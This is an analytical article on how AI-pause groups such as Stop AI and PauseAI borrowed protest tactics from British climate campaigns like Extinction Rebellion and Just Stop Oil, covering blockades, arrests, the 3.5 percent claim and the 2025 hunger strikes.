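# Climate direct-action tactics in the movements to pause or stop AI

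## How climate groups used disruption, from Extinction Rebellion to Just Stop Oil

Since 2023, several groups that want governments to pause or stop the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have adopted protest methods that British climate campaigners made familiar a few years earlier. Their members have marched on AI companies, blocked office doors, accepted arrest, argued in court that a greater danger excused their offences, and gone on hunger strike. People who share their fear of AI disagree about whether any of this helps. Some think governments will only respond to nonviolent law-breaking, others want protest to stay within the law, and still others would avoid street protest altogether. Because the climate movement has a longer record and researchers have studied it far more closely, much of the argument about AI protest is about what the climate groups achieved.

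Activists and journalists often use "direct action" and "civil disobedience" interchangeably, but the terms mean different things. Direct action is protest that tries to obstruct or confront its target itself, instead of asking a representative to act. *Social movements and the (mis)use of research* (Matthews, 2020) describes how activists from the group Ende Gelände occupied an open-pit coal mine in Germany in June 2019 and closed it for several days. Civil disobedience is open, nonviolent law-breaking for a political purpose, by people who accept the risk of arrest. Someone who sits down on a London bridge to make ministers cut emissions is committing civil disobedience but not direct action, because the protest's target is the government, not the bridge. Some protests are both, and the British groups tended to use "direct action" for nearly anything disruptive.

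### The campaigns, 2018 to 2025

Extinction Rebellion (XR) grew out of Rising Up!, a small British activist network, in spring 2018. Its founders included Gail Bradbrook and Roger Hallam, who had been writing a doctorate on how radical protest succeeds. On 31 October 2018, more than 1,000 supporters blocked the roads around Parliament Square in London while XR issued a "declaration of rebellion", and police arrested 15 people, according to Peace News' *XR bursts into action*.

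On 17 November 2018, Extinction Rebellion (XR) supporters blocked five bridges over the Thames: Southwark, Blackfriars, Waterloo, Westminster and Lambeth. XR had told the police beforehand which bridges they would block. It put the turnout at more than 6,000 in its press release, *First time in living memory central London's bridges blocked by protest group* (2018), issued when police had made 22 arrests. Police made 85 arrests in total that day, according to Democracy Now!'s *London* (2018).

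XR made three demands of the government. The first was to admit the truth about the ecological emergency and reverse the policies that made it worse. The second was to pass binding measures to reduce consumption and cut carbon emissions to net zero by 2025, 25 years before the date given by the UN's climate science panel. The third was to create a national citizens' assembly, made up of randomly selected members of the public, to oversee the changes.

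Extinction Rebellion's bigger London protest began on 15 April 2019 and lasted ten days. Supporters occupied Marble Arch, Oxford Circus, Waterloo Bridge, Piccadilly Circus and Parliament Square, put a pink boat in the middle of Oxford Circus, and glued themselves to a train and to the entrance of the London Stock Exchange. Crowd estimates ran to tens of thousands, according to the BBC's *Extinction Rebellion Protests*. Police deployed more than 1,000 officers and made 1,130 arrests, but had charged only 69 people by the end. The occupations closed 55 bus routes and affected half a million people, according to a police figure in Michigan Public's *Protests Calling For Climate Action Disrupt London For 3rd Day*. Barry Nash, who managed delivery drivers, had sent them all home because they could not get through. He told reporters that he generally supported the protesters' goals but not their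 methods. Police made 1,832 arrests during a second round of protests, which lasted two weeks that October.

By 2021 some campaigners had concluded that the government was ignoring XR. They formed Insulate Britain, which made the narrower demand that the state insulate all social housing by 2025 and refit every home by 2030. Between 13 September and 4 November 2021 its supporters sat down on the M25 around London, other motorways, and roads at the Port of Dover. The group later called the campaign a failure.

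Just Stop Oil appeared in 2022 and demanded an end to new oil and gas projects. Its supporters blocked roads and walked slowly in front of traffic, and Hallam was convicted of conspiracy in 2024 over a plan to block the M25. The museum protests made the group famous abroad. Smithsonian Magazine's *Climate Activists Say They Will Stop Throwing Soup* lists several of the group's protests: tomato soup thrown over the glass covering Van Gogh's *Sunflowers* in 2022, hammer blows to the Magna Carta's protective case, and paint on Charles Darwin's grave. Other supporters threw coloured cornstarch at Stonehenge.

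In *We Quit*, a New Year statement for 2023, Extinction Rebellion (XR) announced a temporary shift away from public disruption and promised to put "attendance over arrest and relationships over roadblocks". It hoped to bring 100,000 people to Parliament that April for a lawful event called The Big One. By XR's estimate, more than 60,000 came over four days, and 200 organisations supported the event under an agreement that ruled out escalation. Big Issue's *Not a single arrest made during Extinction Rebellion's four-day 'The Big One'* reported that police made no arrests, compared with 214 at XR's protests the previous April, and that a senior officer praised the organisers. The government did not meet XR's demands. XR then polled its supporters on next steps, and 79 percent chose civil disobedience and direct action.

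Social scientists would say that XR had moved from the radical flank of the climate movement towards its middle. A radical flank is the part of a movement whose tactics or demands are more extreme than the rest, and a moderate group is an organisation in the same movement with milder ones. Ferns, in *Being hated somehow worked for this climate campaign group*, treats Just Stop Oil as the flank and Friends of the Earth, a long-established environmental charity, as the moderate group. The labels are relative. In October 2018 XR occupied the London offices of Greenpeace, which has a long history of dramatic stunts, and for the next two years XR was the flank. It became comparatively moderate partly because it changed and partly because newer groups were more radical. When the flank's behaviour changes support for the moderate groups, researchers call this a radical flank effect, which is positive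 if support rises and negative if it falls.

On 27 March 2025 Just Stop Oil announced that it would be "hanging up the hi vis" at the end of April. In a statement in The Canary's *Just Stop Oil* (2025), the group said that its demand to end new oil and gas was now government policy, making it one of the most successful civil resistance campaigns in recent history. The government had adopted the policy, but the group was judging its own success, and the governing party may have had reasons other than the protests. Supporters held a last protest in Parliament Square on 26 April.

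### Hallam's theory of disruption

The reasoning behind all this is unusually well documented, because Hallam kept writing it down. Hallam (2019), in *Common Sense for the 21st Century*, a booklet dated the very day that the April occupations began, gives what amounts to a recipe. Thousands of people gather in a capital city. They break the law openly, for instance by blocking roads, and stay strictly nonviolent whatever the police do. They aim at the government and not at companies, because the government makes the rules. And they keep going day after day, since a march that ends by teatime, however large, costs the authorities very little. After one or two weeks of this, Hallam wrote, a regime is highly likely to collapse or to concede structural change. (A few lines later the proposal is merely "substantially possible".)

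Disruption first brings coverage, which raises the issue's salience, meaning how much it is on people's minds, as distinct from which side they take. A driver stuck behind a climate blockade may think about the climate all afternoon without becoming any more sympathetic to the protesters. Hallam warned that if protesters rely on economic cost alone, or begin with it, onlookers who feel unfairly hit will tend to side with the opponent. Barry Nash at his traffic light is more or less the kind of onlooker Hallam meant.

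Arrest is supposed to deal with that problem. People who sit in a road with nothing but their bodies, and let the police carry them away, show that they mean it. Hallam expected sympathisers to be moved and critics to feel at least a grudging respect. He therefore advised against "lock-ons", the tubes and chains activists use to fasten themselves in place. They make a blockade last longer, but they also make the people in it look less vulnerable and more like professional activists. Hundreds of arrests in one day would also be a major news story. He thought it useful to have a few people in prison before the main event, and suggested they get there by reading out long statements in court over the judge's objections.

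Hallam argues that sacrifice then attracts recruits, and that the crowd grows as long as more people join than the police remove. If the police arrest 1,000 people in a day, the news reaches two million, and one in a thousand of those decides to come, 2,000 people replace the 1,000 and the crowd is 1,000 larger than before. Much of his practical advice is about getting more people to join. He advises organisers to announce everything in advance, so that strangers can join and take time off work, and to meet the police beforehand and be polite, so that arrests go calmly and beginners come back. He estimated that around 80 percent of the people on the five bridges were first-timers. Mass arrest also requires someone to go first, a problem Hallam had met years earlier while organising a rent strike in London. Tenants were angry enough to strike but would not do it alone, so his canvassers asked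 each of them whether they would strike if enough others did.

The last step in Hallam's account is a dilemma for the state. If the authorities leave the occupation alone, it grows and they lose authority. If they clear it by force, the arrests "backfire" and bring more people out. Their only way out is to negotiate. Hallam drew this pattern from cases such as Leipzig in 1989 and Birmingham, Alabama, in 1963. In Leipzig, weekly demonstrations against the East German regime grew from about 6,500 people to 17,000, then 60,000, then 105,000. In Birmingham, police arrested 1,000 young people marching against segregation on the first day and 3,000 on the second, and the city gave way within about a week.

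Hallam picked those examples because they ended in victory, so they don't show how often the same plan fails. His own booklet includes a small failure. In March 2019 XR supporters poured fake blood over the ground at Downing Street, expecting that police would have to arrest them for criminal damage. The police made no arrests, and Hallam concluded that the authorities wanted to deny the protest publicity. So the state has a third option, which is to let a protest pass and wait for people to go home. That is easier when protesters pour fake blood than when they occupy five road junctions. But even the April occupations, which led to 1,130 arrests, ended with a closing ceremony in Hyde Park, and the environment minister, Michael Gove, remarked that the activists' point had been made. XR got coverage and a good deal of sympathy, and it credited the people who went to the cells with Parliament's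 declaration of a climate emergency soon afterwards. But the government did not fall or hand power to a citizens' assembly.

Hallam continued to argue that repression would backfire. Hallam (2025), a collection of his articles, includes an essay from September 2023 on why harsher policing ought to help. In a liberal country, he argued, protesters have to do something strange to be imprisoned, such as damaging an oil refinery, and the public is unmoved because ordinary people do not do such things. Once police start to arrest people for walking down a road or wearing a Just Stop Oil T-shirt, members of the public can imagine being arrested themselves. Joining also becomes easier, since anyone can walk down a road. He admitted that repression can also put people off, but he dismissed this as the self-serving fatalism of pessimists and offered no figures on which effect is larger. His argument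 fits awkwardly with XR's position nine months earlier, when it cited the criminalisation of protest among its reasons for asking people to turn up without getting arrested.

### The 3.5 percent claim

Hallam gave various figures for how many people the plan would need. He said it would take 5,000 to 10,000 to begin an occupation, and a few hundred thousand active lawbreakers and supporters to bring structural change within reach. XR's speakers and websites more often cited a figure of 3.5 percent from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth. They told audiences that governments inevitably concede or collapse if that share of the population joins in active, sustained protest. In New Left Review's *Hot Earth Rebels*, an XR member calculated that this would mean about two million people in the United Kingdom.

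The figure comes from data that Chenoweth and Maria Stephan assembled on 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. They published the results in a 2011 book, *Why Civil Resistance Works*. They counted a campaign as a success if it achieved its stated aims within two years of its end and discernibly contributed to the outcome. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded about twice as often as violent ones. Only later, while preparing a workshop for activists, did Chenoweth notice that every campaign in the data that had mobilised at least 3.5 percent of the population had won. Chenoweth presented the finding in a popular talk in 2013.

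The campaigns differed from climate protest in their aims. All 323 sought to overthrow a regime, end an occupation or secede from a state, as in the Philippines in 1986 or Serbia in 2000. Carlyle (2019) pointed out in *XR* that none of the attempts to bring down a regime took place in a western industrial democracy. Matthews, who was active in XR in New Zealand, went through the data and found no nonviolent campaigns from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, New Zealand, France or Italy, and none that sought an environmental law from an elected parliament.

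Matthews also gave a reason to expect the difference to matter. An autocrat facing a mass movement can do little besides use force, which can expose how little support he has. An elected government can accept a few of the demands, offer the leaders a seat on a committee, or restrict protest by law and still claim a mandate. A campaign to remove a dictator succeeds when he leaves, but a government that yields to climate protesters has to keep cutting emissions for decades after the protests end. Asked in a 2016 radio interview about campaigns for reform within democracies, Chenoweth said that nobody knew yet.

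Since then, the case for the rule has weakened even for the nonviolent mass movements it describes. Chenoweth (2024), in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, describes the figure as a summary of past cases and not necessarily a prescription. Newer research found an exception in Bahrain between 2011 and 2014, where more than 6 percent of the population took part at the peak and the movement still failed decisively. Most of the nonviolent mass movements that succeeded never reached 3.5 percent, so the number is not a minimum either.

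No British climate protest came close enough to the 3.5 percent threshold to test it. By XR's own estimate, The Big One, a lawful event, drew about 3 percent of the required two million people. New Zealand nominally reached the threshold on 27 September 2019, when some 170,000 people, 3.5 percent of the country, joined the climate strike. Greenpeace's branch there announced that this was enough to change the world, but the strike lasted one day and the strikers were not trying to remove their government. Later that year, XR spokesman Rupert Read made what may be the best objection from inside the movement. He told a meeting in Sheffield that the campaigns that passed 3.5 percent had set out to speak to most of their country, and that they passed the figure as a side effect of succeeding, without ever aiming for it.

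## The case for blocking AI company offices

Stop AI has borrowed more openly from British climate campaigns than any other group that wants AI development stopped. It is a small organisation in the San Francisco Bay Area, and many of its members once shared a house in West Oakland. Since October 2024 its supporters have blocked the doors of OpenAI and accepted arrest. Their reasoning resembles Extinction Rebellion's, but they believe the catastrophe would be larger and that there is less time to prevent it.

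### The split from PauseAI

Stop AI's founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, met through PauseAI, a protest network that the Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023 to demand a temporary halt to training the most powerful AI systems. Kirchner was a former electrical engineering technician from Seattle. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* traces Stop AI to a social media hashtag, "No AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The two groups worked together for a while. The Decoder reported that in 2024 dozens of people from PauseAI and No AGI demonstrated outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters, partly because OpenAI had dropped its rule against military use of its models.

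Kirchner and Reichstadter wanted to break the law, and PauseAI's leaders would not allow it. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, quotes Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, as saying "I kicked them out." Morgan (2026), in *Inside the AI resistance*, gives a gentler account, in which the two men had bonded over civil resistance and left to practise it. In both accounts, the split was over tactics. The two men founded Stop AI later in 2024.

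Reichstadter brought tactics and a theory of protest to AI from earlier campaigns, but only the fasting came from a climate protest. In April 2022 he fasted for two weeks outside the office of the mayor of Miami-Dade County, Florida, to draw attention to climate change. That June he spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington, D.C., after the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade, which had protected abortion rights. He also chained himself to a security fence in the same cause. From the bridge he recorded a video telling people that "civil resistance works", which is nearly the title of Chenoweth and Stephan's book.

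### Why break the law

In a proposal from about the end of 2024, Stop AI asked governments to ban AGI permanently, destroy every existing model as capable as OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4, and disband the companies that make such models. It also wanted a cap on the computation used to train any neural network, first at 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, about what GPT-4 took, and later at 10¹². A laptop can perform 10¹² operations in seconds, so the lower cap would outlaw almost every neural network in use, including small, single-purpose ones. Stop AI accepted that phasing these systems out quickly might bring down infrastructure, but said this would still be better than extinction.

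Stop AI's argument for breaking the law starts from the companies' own admission of the danger. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Stop AI asks why anyone should be free to build something that its own builder thinks might kill everyone. It also argues that no experiment could show that a system smarter than people will stay safe forever, and that people have wiped out many less intelligent species. Because nobody could undo the mistake, the group thinks the builders should have to prove their systems are safe, which it believes they can never do.

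Stop AI then argues that there is very little time. It places the point of no return at the moment when AI becomes better than the best human researchers at inventing new AI. After that, AI systems designing and training their own more capable successors (recursive self-improvement) could lead quickly to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. The group has collected forecasts from people such as Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman, some of which put AGI a year or two away. It admits that these might be wrong but argues that activists who prepare for AGI next year lose little if it takes ten years, whereas planning for ten years would lose them everything if AGI came in one.

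This is the best part of the case because it doesn't depend on exact odds. But it understates the harm a false alarm does. People who go to jail over a deadline that passes without incident will find it harder to be taken seriously about the next one.

Stop AI argued for blockades over lobbying by citing 2023 polls from the AI Policy Institute, an American advocacy group, in which 72 percent of Americans wanted AI development to slow down and 63 percent said regulators should actively prevent superintelligence. Stop AI concluded that the public had already made up its mind and that the government was ignoring it. It therefore called the US government tyrannical, and on that basis applied Chenoweth's findings about tyrannies to the United States. Remmelt Ellen, an organiser who posts under his first name, interpreted the same polls more cautiously in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (Remmelt,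 2024). He noted that clicking an answer in a survey commits nobody to anything. He expected most Americans not to feel strongly yet, and hoped that blockades would show worried people that they could act.

Whether lawful methods had failed by the time the blockades began depends on how soon one expects AGI. PauseAI was then about 17 months old. Someone who expects AGI within a year or two would consider 17 months without a law a failure, while someone with a longer horizon would say that the lobbying had barely started.

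The remaining argument is that blockades are proportionate to the threat. A person who sits in a doorway disrupts the company for some hours and risks a misdemeanour charge. Reichstadter told bystanders at one blockade that people have a "right of necessity" to stop an imminent threat to their lives by nonviolent means. The group's proposal said more bluntly that criminal records do not matter if everyone is dead. Wynd Kaufmyn, who taught computer science at a San Francisco college for more than 40 years before joining the group, told reporters that she saw a credible risk of extinction within one to three years. According to KQED, the local public broadcaster, she asked them what they would do if they believed the same. The question is also awkward for PauseAI's members, many of whom believe something close to this but do not block offices.

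But a small crime to prevent a large harm is justified only if it helps prevent that harm, and Stop AI gave two different accounts of how blockades would help. In the first, they stop AI development directly. Stop AI's proposal claimed that a small group could "very easily" stop AGI by repeatedly barricading the entrances of AI offices and data centres. That is hard to believe, because engineers can work from home, models train on machines in distant buildings, and the blockades Stop AI carried out were at offices. In the second, blockades draw attention, which brings in recruits until they make up 3.5 percent of the population, or about 12 million people in the United States. The proposal also cited Just Stop Oil, which it credited with ending new British oil and gas licences with the support of far less than 1 percent of the public. If that is correct, Stop AI doesn't need 12 million people,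 but otherwise it has lost its only recent precedent.

Ellen's version of the case was the most modest and the easiest to defend. In it, a small group at the gate could be "a thorn in OpenAI's side" and make the company's conduct better known, but stopping AI would also take many other communities working to restrict the data, labour, uses and hardware that the companies depend on.

### The claim of 99 percent certainty

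When Stop AI announced its first blockade, it told the press that AGI had a greater than 99 percent chance of causing human extinction. People who otherwise supported the group immediately objected. One commenter on *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* expressed respect for the plan but asked the group to drop the figure, because even natural supporters in PauseAI would have to preface any endorsement by saying they disagreed with it. Others thought the press release read like the work of cranks and would ruin both the legal defence and the publicity. On another forum, readers voted Ellen's post down to minus 13.

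Ellen defended the figure by arguing that complicated machines that interact with the world fail in ways their designers did not foresee. An AGI that maintained itself would keep producing such failures for as long as it existed, and no control system could track and correct them all, so over a long enough period one would almost certainly be fatal to people. He also argued from natural selection that the machine parts best at surviving and getting themselves copied will become the most common, and that the surroundings that suit them will not suit human bodies.

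The sceptics had good replies. One pointed out that failures in semiconductor factories do not accumulate until they kill everyone inside, because people and automated systems notice errors and fix them. Ellen answered that a factory depends on living workers and a human economy, which limits how dangerous it can become, and that an AGI able to run its own supply chain would have no such limit. Another commenter suggested that an AGI could split itself into many independent agents, so that the rest could restrain any one that went wrong, much as a democracy survives a few mad citizens. Ellen replied that citizens have similar bodily needs, which machines do not share. His point about the factory is reasonable, but it shows only that safeguards have limits. The 99 percent figure requires every safeguard to fail, and nothing in the exchange shows that they would.

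A further difficulty, mostly overlooked in the thread, is that Ellen's near certainty concerns the long run. The short deadline came from his colleagues, and he wrote that "AGI in a year" made no sense to him. The case for a blockade this month depends on a serious risk soon, and the 99 percent figure would not establish one even if it were right.

Stop AI had also wrongly said that experts put the chance of extinction at 14 to 30 percent. That range combined a mean from one survey with a median from another. A commenter objected that the median answer in the first survey was 5 percent. Ellen checked and posted a correction saying that the 14 percent was a mean, for a question that covered extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" within 100 years.

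By the following summer the group had changed its pitch. In a press release for a protest on 25 July 2025, Stop AI (2025) left out the 99 percent and cited a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, from which it took a 19 percent chance of extinction. It rested its case on the burden of proof. This is a better argument, and the blockades never needed more. Most people would want somebody to intervene at 19 percent, or at 5. (The title of the press release was still "Stop AI, Or We're All Gonna Die!")

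The tone softened further that autumn, when the members elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, who thought that people shut down when they are too frightened. Kaufmyn told Morgan that the group wanted to be honest about the stakes without being "all doom", and that it now talked about surveillance, autonomous weapons and lost jobs as well as extinction. Ellen came to a similar view. After Kirchner, whom the group had expelled over an alleged assault, went missing that November, Ellen publicly asked activists to stop saying that AGI might kill everyone by 2027.

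### Which methods came from the climate movement

Stop AI openly borrowed from Just Stop Oil. Its proposal cited the British group's roadblocks and its barricades at company entrances as tactics that worked, and described the barricades as a tactic "which we also use". Extinction Rebellion had earlier used the same 3.5 percent target. The necessity defence is the legal argument that a minor crime was justified because it was needed to prevent a greater harm. Stop AI adopted it from climate defendants, who, as Ellen acknowledged, had used it with mixed results. Announcing the time and place a week ahead is a standard Hallam tactic, and so was the plan to return to the gate after every release until a court kept the organisers in custody.

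Hallam's ideas also featured in a defence of the group. A commenter who disliked the whole approach predicted that someone would soon throw soup at a painting over AI, and warned that such stunts make a cause look low-status to people in Silicon Valley. Another commenter replied with a summary of Hallam's lectures. According to the summary, onlookers who say they support the cause but hate the methods are still declaring their support. Unpopular tactics also attract the few people willing to take risks and leave out passive sympathisers, who can hinder a movement more than they help it. The same commenter rejected Hallam's hostility to gradual reform and argued that moderates and extremists have to learn to work together.

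Some links between the climate and AI movements are personal. After the turmoil of late 2025, members of Extinction Rebellion mentored Stop AI on how to look after its people. In February 2026, Hallam announced the launch of Pull the Plug, a British group that wants ordinary people to have a say in how AI is used.

Stop AI departed from Hallam's strategy in one respect, bringing a handful of people to a company's front door where Hallam wanted thousands confronting the government. This tactic is both direct action and civil disobedience, and is closer to Ende Gelände's coal mine occupation than to Extinction Rebellion's bridge blockades. It also doesn't create the dilemma that Hallam hoped to create for the state, since police can clear a handful of people from a doorway in an afternoon with few people noticing.

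Other methods have older or different roots. Activists were sitting down in the entrances of businesses long before the climate movement existed. Ellen cited the 1963 Children's March in Birmingham, which Hallam also used as an example, so the civil rights example may have reached Ellen second-hand. Reichstadter's chain had a precedent in his abortion protests, and Kaufmyn met the two founders at a demonstration for Palestine outside a US air force base. She had moved to Berkeley decades earlier for its radical politics, and described her reasons for joining Stop AI as anti-establishment and anti-fascist. The group's best-known stunt, which was not based on roadblocks, took place in November 2025, when an investigator from the public defender's office walked on stage during a talk by Altman and served him with a subpoena to testify at the members' trial.

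### The blockades of OpenAI, 2024 and 2025

Stop AI scheduled its first sit-in for noon on 21 October 2024, at the entrance gate of OpenAI's San Francisco office. It demanded a permanent end to AGI development. Ellen named only two people, Kirchner and Reichstadter, as ready to be arrested repeatedly. The blockades continued through the winter, and several members were already facing charges from the 2024 protests when they planned the next large protest.

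The protest took place on Saturday 22 February 2025, at OpenAI's newer headquarters on Third Street. Beforehand the group said that at least six people would risk arrest by sitting in front of the doors, according to Fox LA's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*. Kirchner announced through a bullhorn that they would lock the company's doors, and invited anyone who agreed to join them. Reichstadter padlocked a steel chain through the front door's handles, and he, Kaufmyn and others sat down against the door. They called for OpenAI to close and for governments to ban AGI. Some also wanted a fuller investigation into the death of Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI employee who had accused the company of breaking copyright law.

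OpenAI rang the police. By the account in the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*, officers told the protesters that they were on private property and could carry on if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. They refused. Police arrested three people, Reichstadter among them, and cut the chain. (A jury later convicted Kaufmyn over the protest.)

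The protesters could have kept their signs, chants and audience by accepting the offer to move a few feet to the sidewalk. Staying added only the obstruction and the arrests, so Stop AI's case depends on the value of those two things. KQED noted that the offices were closed on Saturdays, which left very little to obstruct, and the action did nothing to slow OpenAI down. Reichstadter later defended the blockades between October and February on other grounds, saying that they had "gotten attention around the world" and were the reason Altman had received a subpoena. He was right about the subpoena, since without the charges there would have been no trial to call Altman to.

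A judge then ordered Reichstadter to stay away from OpenAI's premises. On 3 December 2025 he announced online that he would keep protesting there, and the next day police arrested him outside the headquarters for allegedly violating the order. He was protesting alone, calling for an end to the race to superintelligence. On 5 December he was still in the county jail, held without bond.

### Climate groups join in, 2026

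By then, climate organisations had begun taking an interest in AI companies. In the summer of 2025, two Extinction Rebellion activists sprayed chalk slogans about Mark Zuckerberg and Donald Trump on the windows of Meta's New York office. American climate groups went further in 2026.

On Monday 10 August 2026, more than 30 student activists walked into the lobby of the Gallup Building in Washington, D.C., where OpenAI has a lobbying office. The Sunrise Movement, a youth climate group, and QuitGPT, a campaign against OpenAI's products, organised the protest. Wilkins (2026) reported in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* that the activists unrolled a banner reading "Stop Stealing Our Future", held up signs saying that OpenAI had bought their senator, and stayed for two hours. Police then arrested 13 of them for unlawful entry. The sit-in was part of a month of protests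 in more than 20 states under the slogan "Dump Big Tech", which called on politicians to cut their ties with the industry. Raya Gupta, a student organiser, spoke about jobs after college, clean drinking water and elections that technology companies keep buying, but did not mention extinction.

The sit-in was also closer to Hallam's plan than anything Stop AI had done, since its real target was politicians and it took place in a building a company uses to influence them. It led to roughly four times as many arrests as the 2025 protest in which doors were chained. Unlike Stop AI, which began as a household, Sunrise is a national organisation with members to call on.

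The next protests came on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, first sold shares to the public. More than 100 people gathered outside its headquarters on Howard Street in San Francisco. Pho (2026), reporting for the local news site Mission Local in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*, saw police handcuff at least four people for blocking the front doors to the lobby. Stop AI demonstrators stayed with their signs afterwards, while officers formed a wall across the entrance. A police lieutenant told Pho that the four would get a ticket and a court date and then be released.

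The main demand in San Francisco was a ban on recursive self-improvement, a step that the companies themselves describe as dangerous. Anthropic had written on its website that the technology might arrive sooner than most institutions are ready for, and had warned investors in its share prospectus of catastrophic risks to humanity. The demand was far narrower than destroying every model at the level of GPT-4, which may have helped turnout. KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) reported that the crowd included Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September and accused AI leaders of gambling with people's lives. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, gave a speech. Others came because they feared a financial bubble.

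Reichstadter was one of the four people arrested. Seven months earlier, on 14 April 2026, Stop AI had said that he and Kirchner "were removed" from the group in 2025, according to Goldman. Yet Pho identified him as a co-founder of Stop AI, and the crowd chanted the group's name as police dragged one of the blockaders away.

He most likely left the organisation but not the movement around it. The group's July 2025 press release still listed him as a co-founder and a contact. Morgan dates his exit to that August, amid internal disputes, and says that he then acted independently while keeping his ties, including a shared criminal case. Reporters kept calling him a member for months, understandably, because he kept appearing in court beside Kaufmyn. In March 2026 he and Stop AI both joined a march on the San Francisco offices of several AI companies, organised by a different group, Stop the AI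 Race. He also remains a co-founder even after leaving, and people don't have to be members to take part in a sit-in.

Stop AI may have used "removed", which is harsher than "left", because of when it issued the statement. Somebody had tried to firebomb Altman's house four days earlier, and reporters were asking what the group had to do with violence. The statement also mentioned Reichstadter and Kirchner in one sentence, although they had gone at different times and for different reasons. Another possibility is that he had rejoined by November, but neither he nor the group is on record as saying so.

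On the same day in New York, a coalition called Stop Funding Billionaires rallied several dozen people outside the Nasdaq building in Times Square, where Anthropic's shares had begun to trade. *Protestors against Anthropic IPO arrested after rally in Times Square* (Pak, 2026), a photographer's account, again lists Sunrise among the groups present, along with Planet Over Profit, New York Communities for Change and ACT UP, which is known for its AIDS protests. After the speeches, four people sat down in front of the entrance, and police led them away in zip ties. *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic's IPO* (Wilkins, 2026) also reports four people, but says they rushed at the door.

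The New York protesters objected to different harms. They said insiders would be able to sell their shares while slow-moving index funds left teachers' and firefighters' pensions exposed to a crash. They also opposed the US military's use of Claude in its war with Iran, domestic surveillance, and data centres' use of energy and water. One arrested protester summed up the demand as a freeze on reckless AI development and no bailout for the technology companies when the bubble bursts.

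The two crowds used the same tactic against the same company on the same day, with four arrests each, but a government could satisfy either one without doing much for the other. Most of what the New York crowd wanted could be granted while AI companies kept working towards superintelligence. A company could keep out of pension funds, turn down military contracts and pay for its own water and power. Likewise, a ban on recursive self-improvement would not stop the Pentagon from using the existing Claude. The demands do overlap in places, since "freeze" sounds like something Stop AI could sign, and its own proposal already contained bans on mass surveillance and on AI tools that a profession votes to reject.

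## The hunger strikes outside Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Reichstadter has also used a legal tactic, the hunger strike. He began one outside Anthropic in September 2025, between his arrests outside OpenAI. Within two weeks, three other men began fasts, two outside Google DeepMind in London and one in India. No company stopped work, but supporters of one of the demands kept making it after the fasts ended, and they think Google DeepMind's chief executive has since partly agreed to it.

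### Four fasts

Reichstadter, who was 45 and had run a jewellery business in Florida, ate his last dinner on 31 August. On 1 September he set up a folding chair and a chalkboard outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters and began taking only water, vitamins and electrolytes, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London*. Other reports run a day behind. Briefly's *At $183B San Francisco tech company, man's hunger strike enters second week* counts Tuesday 9 September as day eight, though Reichstadter may have been counting completed days. Zhou (2025), in *Man Goes on Hunger Strike in San Francisco*, says he delivered a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 2 September, while The San Francisco Standard says he did so on the first day. The date of the last meal presumably comes from Reichstadter himself, so 1 September is the safer start date.

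By day eight he sat hunched in a wheeled walker, drinking water that a construction worker from Anthropic's building had given him. He said he would keep fasting until Amodei agreed to meet him. Futurism later reported that he fasted for 30 days, so he stopped around the end of September, apparently without a meeting.

Michaël Trazzi, a 29-year-old Frenchman who had done AI safety research at Oxford before turning to films and podcasts, began his fast outside Google DeepMind on 5 September. *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind* (Remmelt, 2025) reposted his announcement the next day. On 11 September, Trazzi announced that he had fainted and was stopping on the advice of two doctors. Denys Sheremet, a student from Amsterdam, had flown in to join him around 7 September, promising to stay for one to three weeks unless Google acted. Sheremet stopped on 23 September after 16 days,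 according to ThePrint's *An IIT & Berkeley graduate is fasting to stop AI takeover*.

The fourth hunger striker was Samuel Shadrach, a 24-year-old from Bengaluru, who streamed his fast on YouTube. ThePrint interviewed him on day 13 of his fast, which was day 23 of Reichstadter's, so he began around 11 September. He had committed to at least 18 days and said he would not fast to death. He was willing to move his fast to the door of an AI company if someone arranged his visa and came up with $20,000.

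Wilkins reported in *Anti-AGI Protester Now on Day Nine of Hunger Strike* that nobody had coordinated the San Francisco and London strikes beforehand, but Trazzi said he would not have been there without Reichstadter's example. The men kept in touch, and on a video call Reichstadter coached Sheremet on nutrition, then told him how Abraham bargained with God to spare Sodom if ten righteous people could be found there, adding, "Let's see if there are 10 people of integrity at Anthropic."

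### What they asked for

Reichstadter wanted Anthropic to stop endangering lives by developing AI, and to use its resources to end the global race through international negotiations. He told Wilkins that if Amodei would not stop, Amodei owed him an explanation, "to my face", of why he thought he had the right to risk other people's lives. This last demand was far easier to meet than the others, since it would have taken Amodei about half an hour.

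Trazzi wanted Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, to state publicly that the company would halt development of frontier models, the most capable ones, if all the other major AI companies agreed to do the same. Sheremet repeated this demand word for word. In *I'm on a hunger strike outside DeepMind's office in London* (2025), an account Trazzi gave to Business Insider on the fourth day of his strike, he asked instead for a promise not to release another frontier model. That promise would not prevent the danger he feared most, AI that automates AI research, because a company could still train stronger models and use them internally.

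Shadrach, the only hunger striker not protesting outside a company, called for a treaty between the United States and China to halt work on superintelligence.

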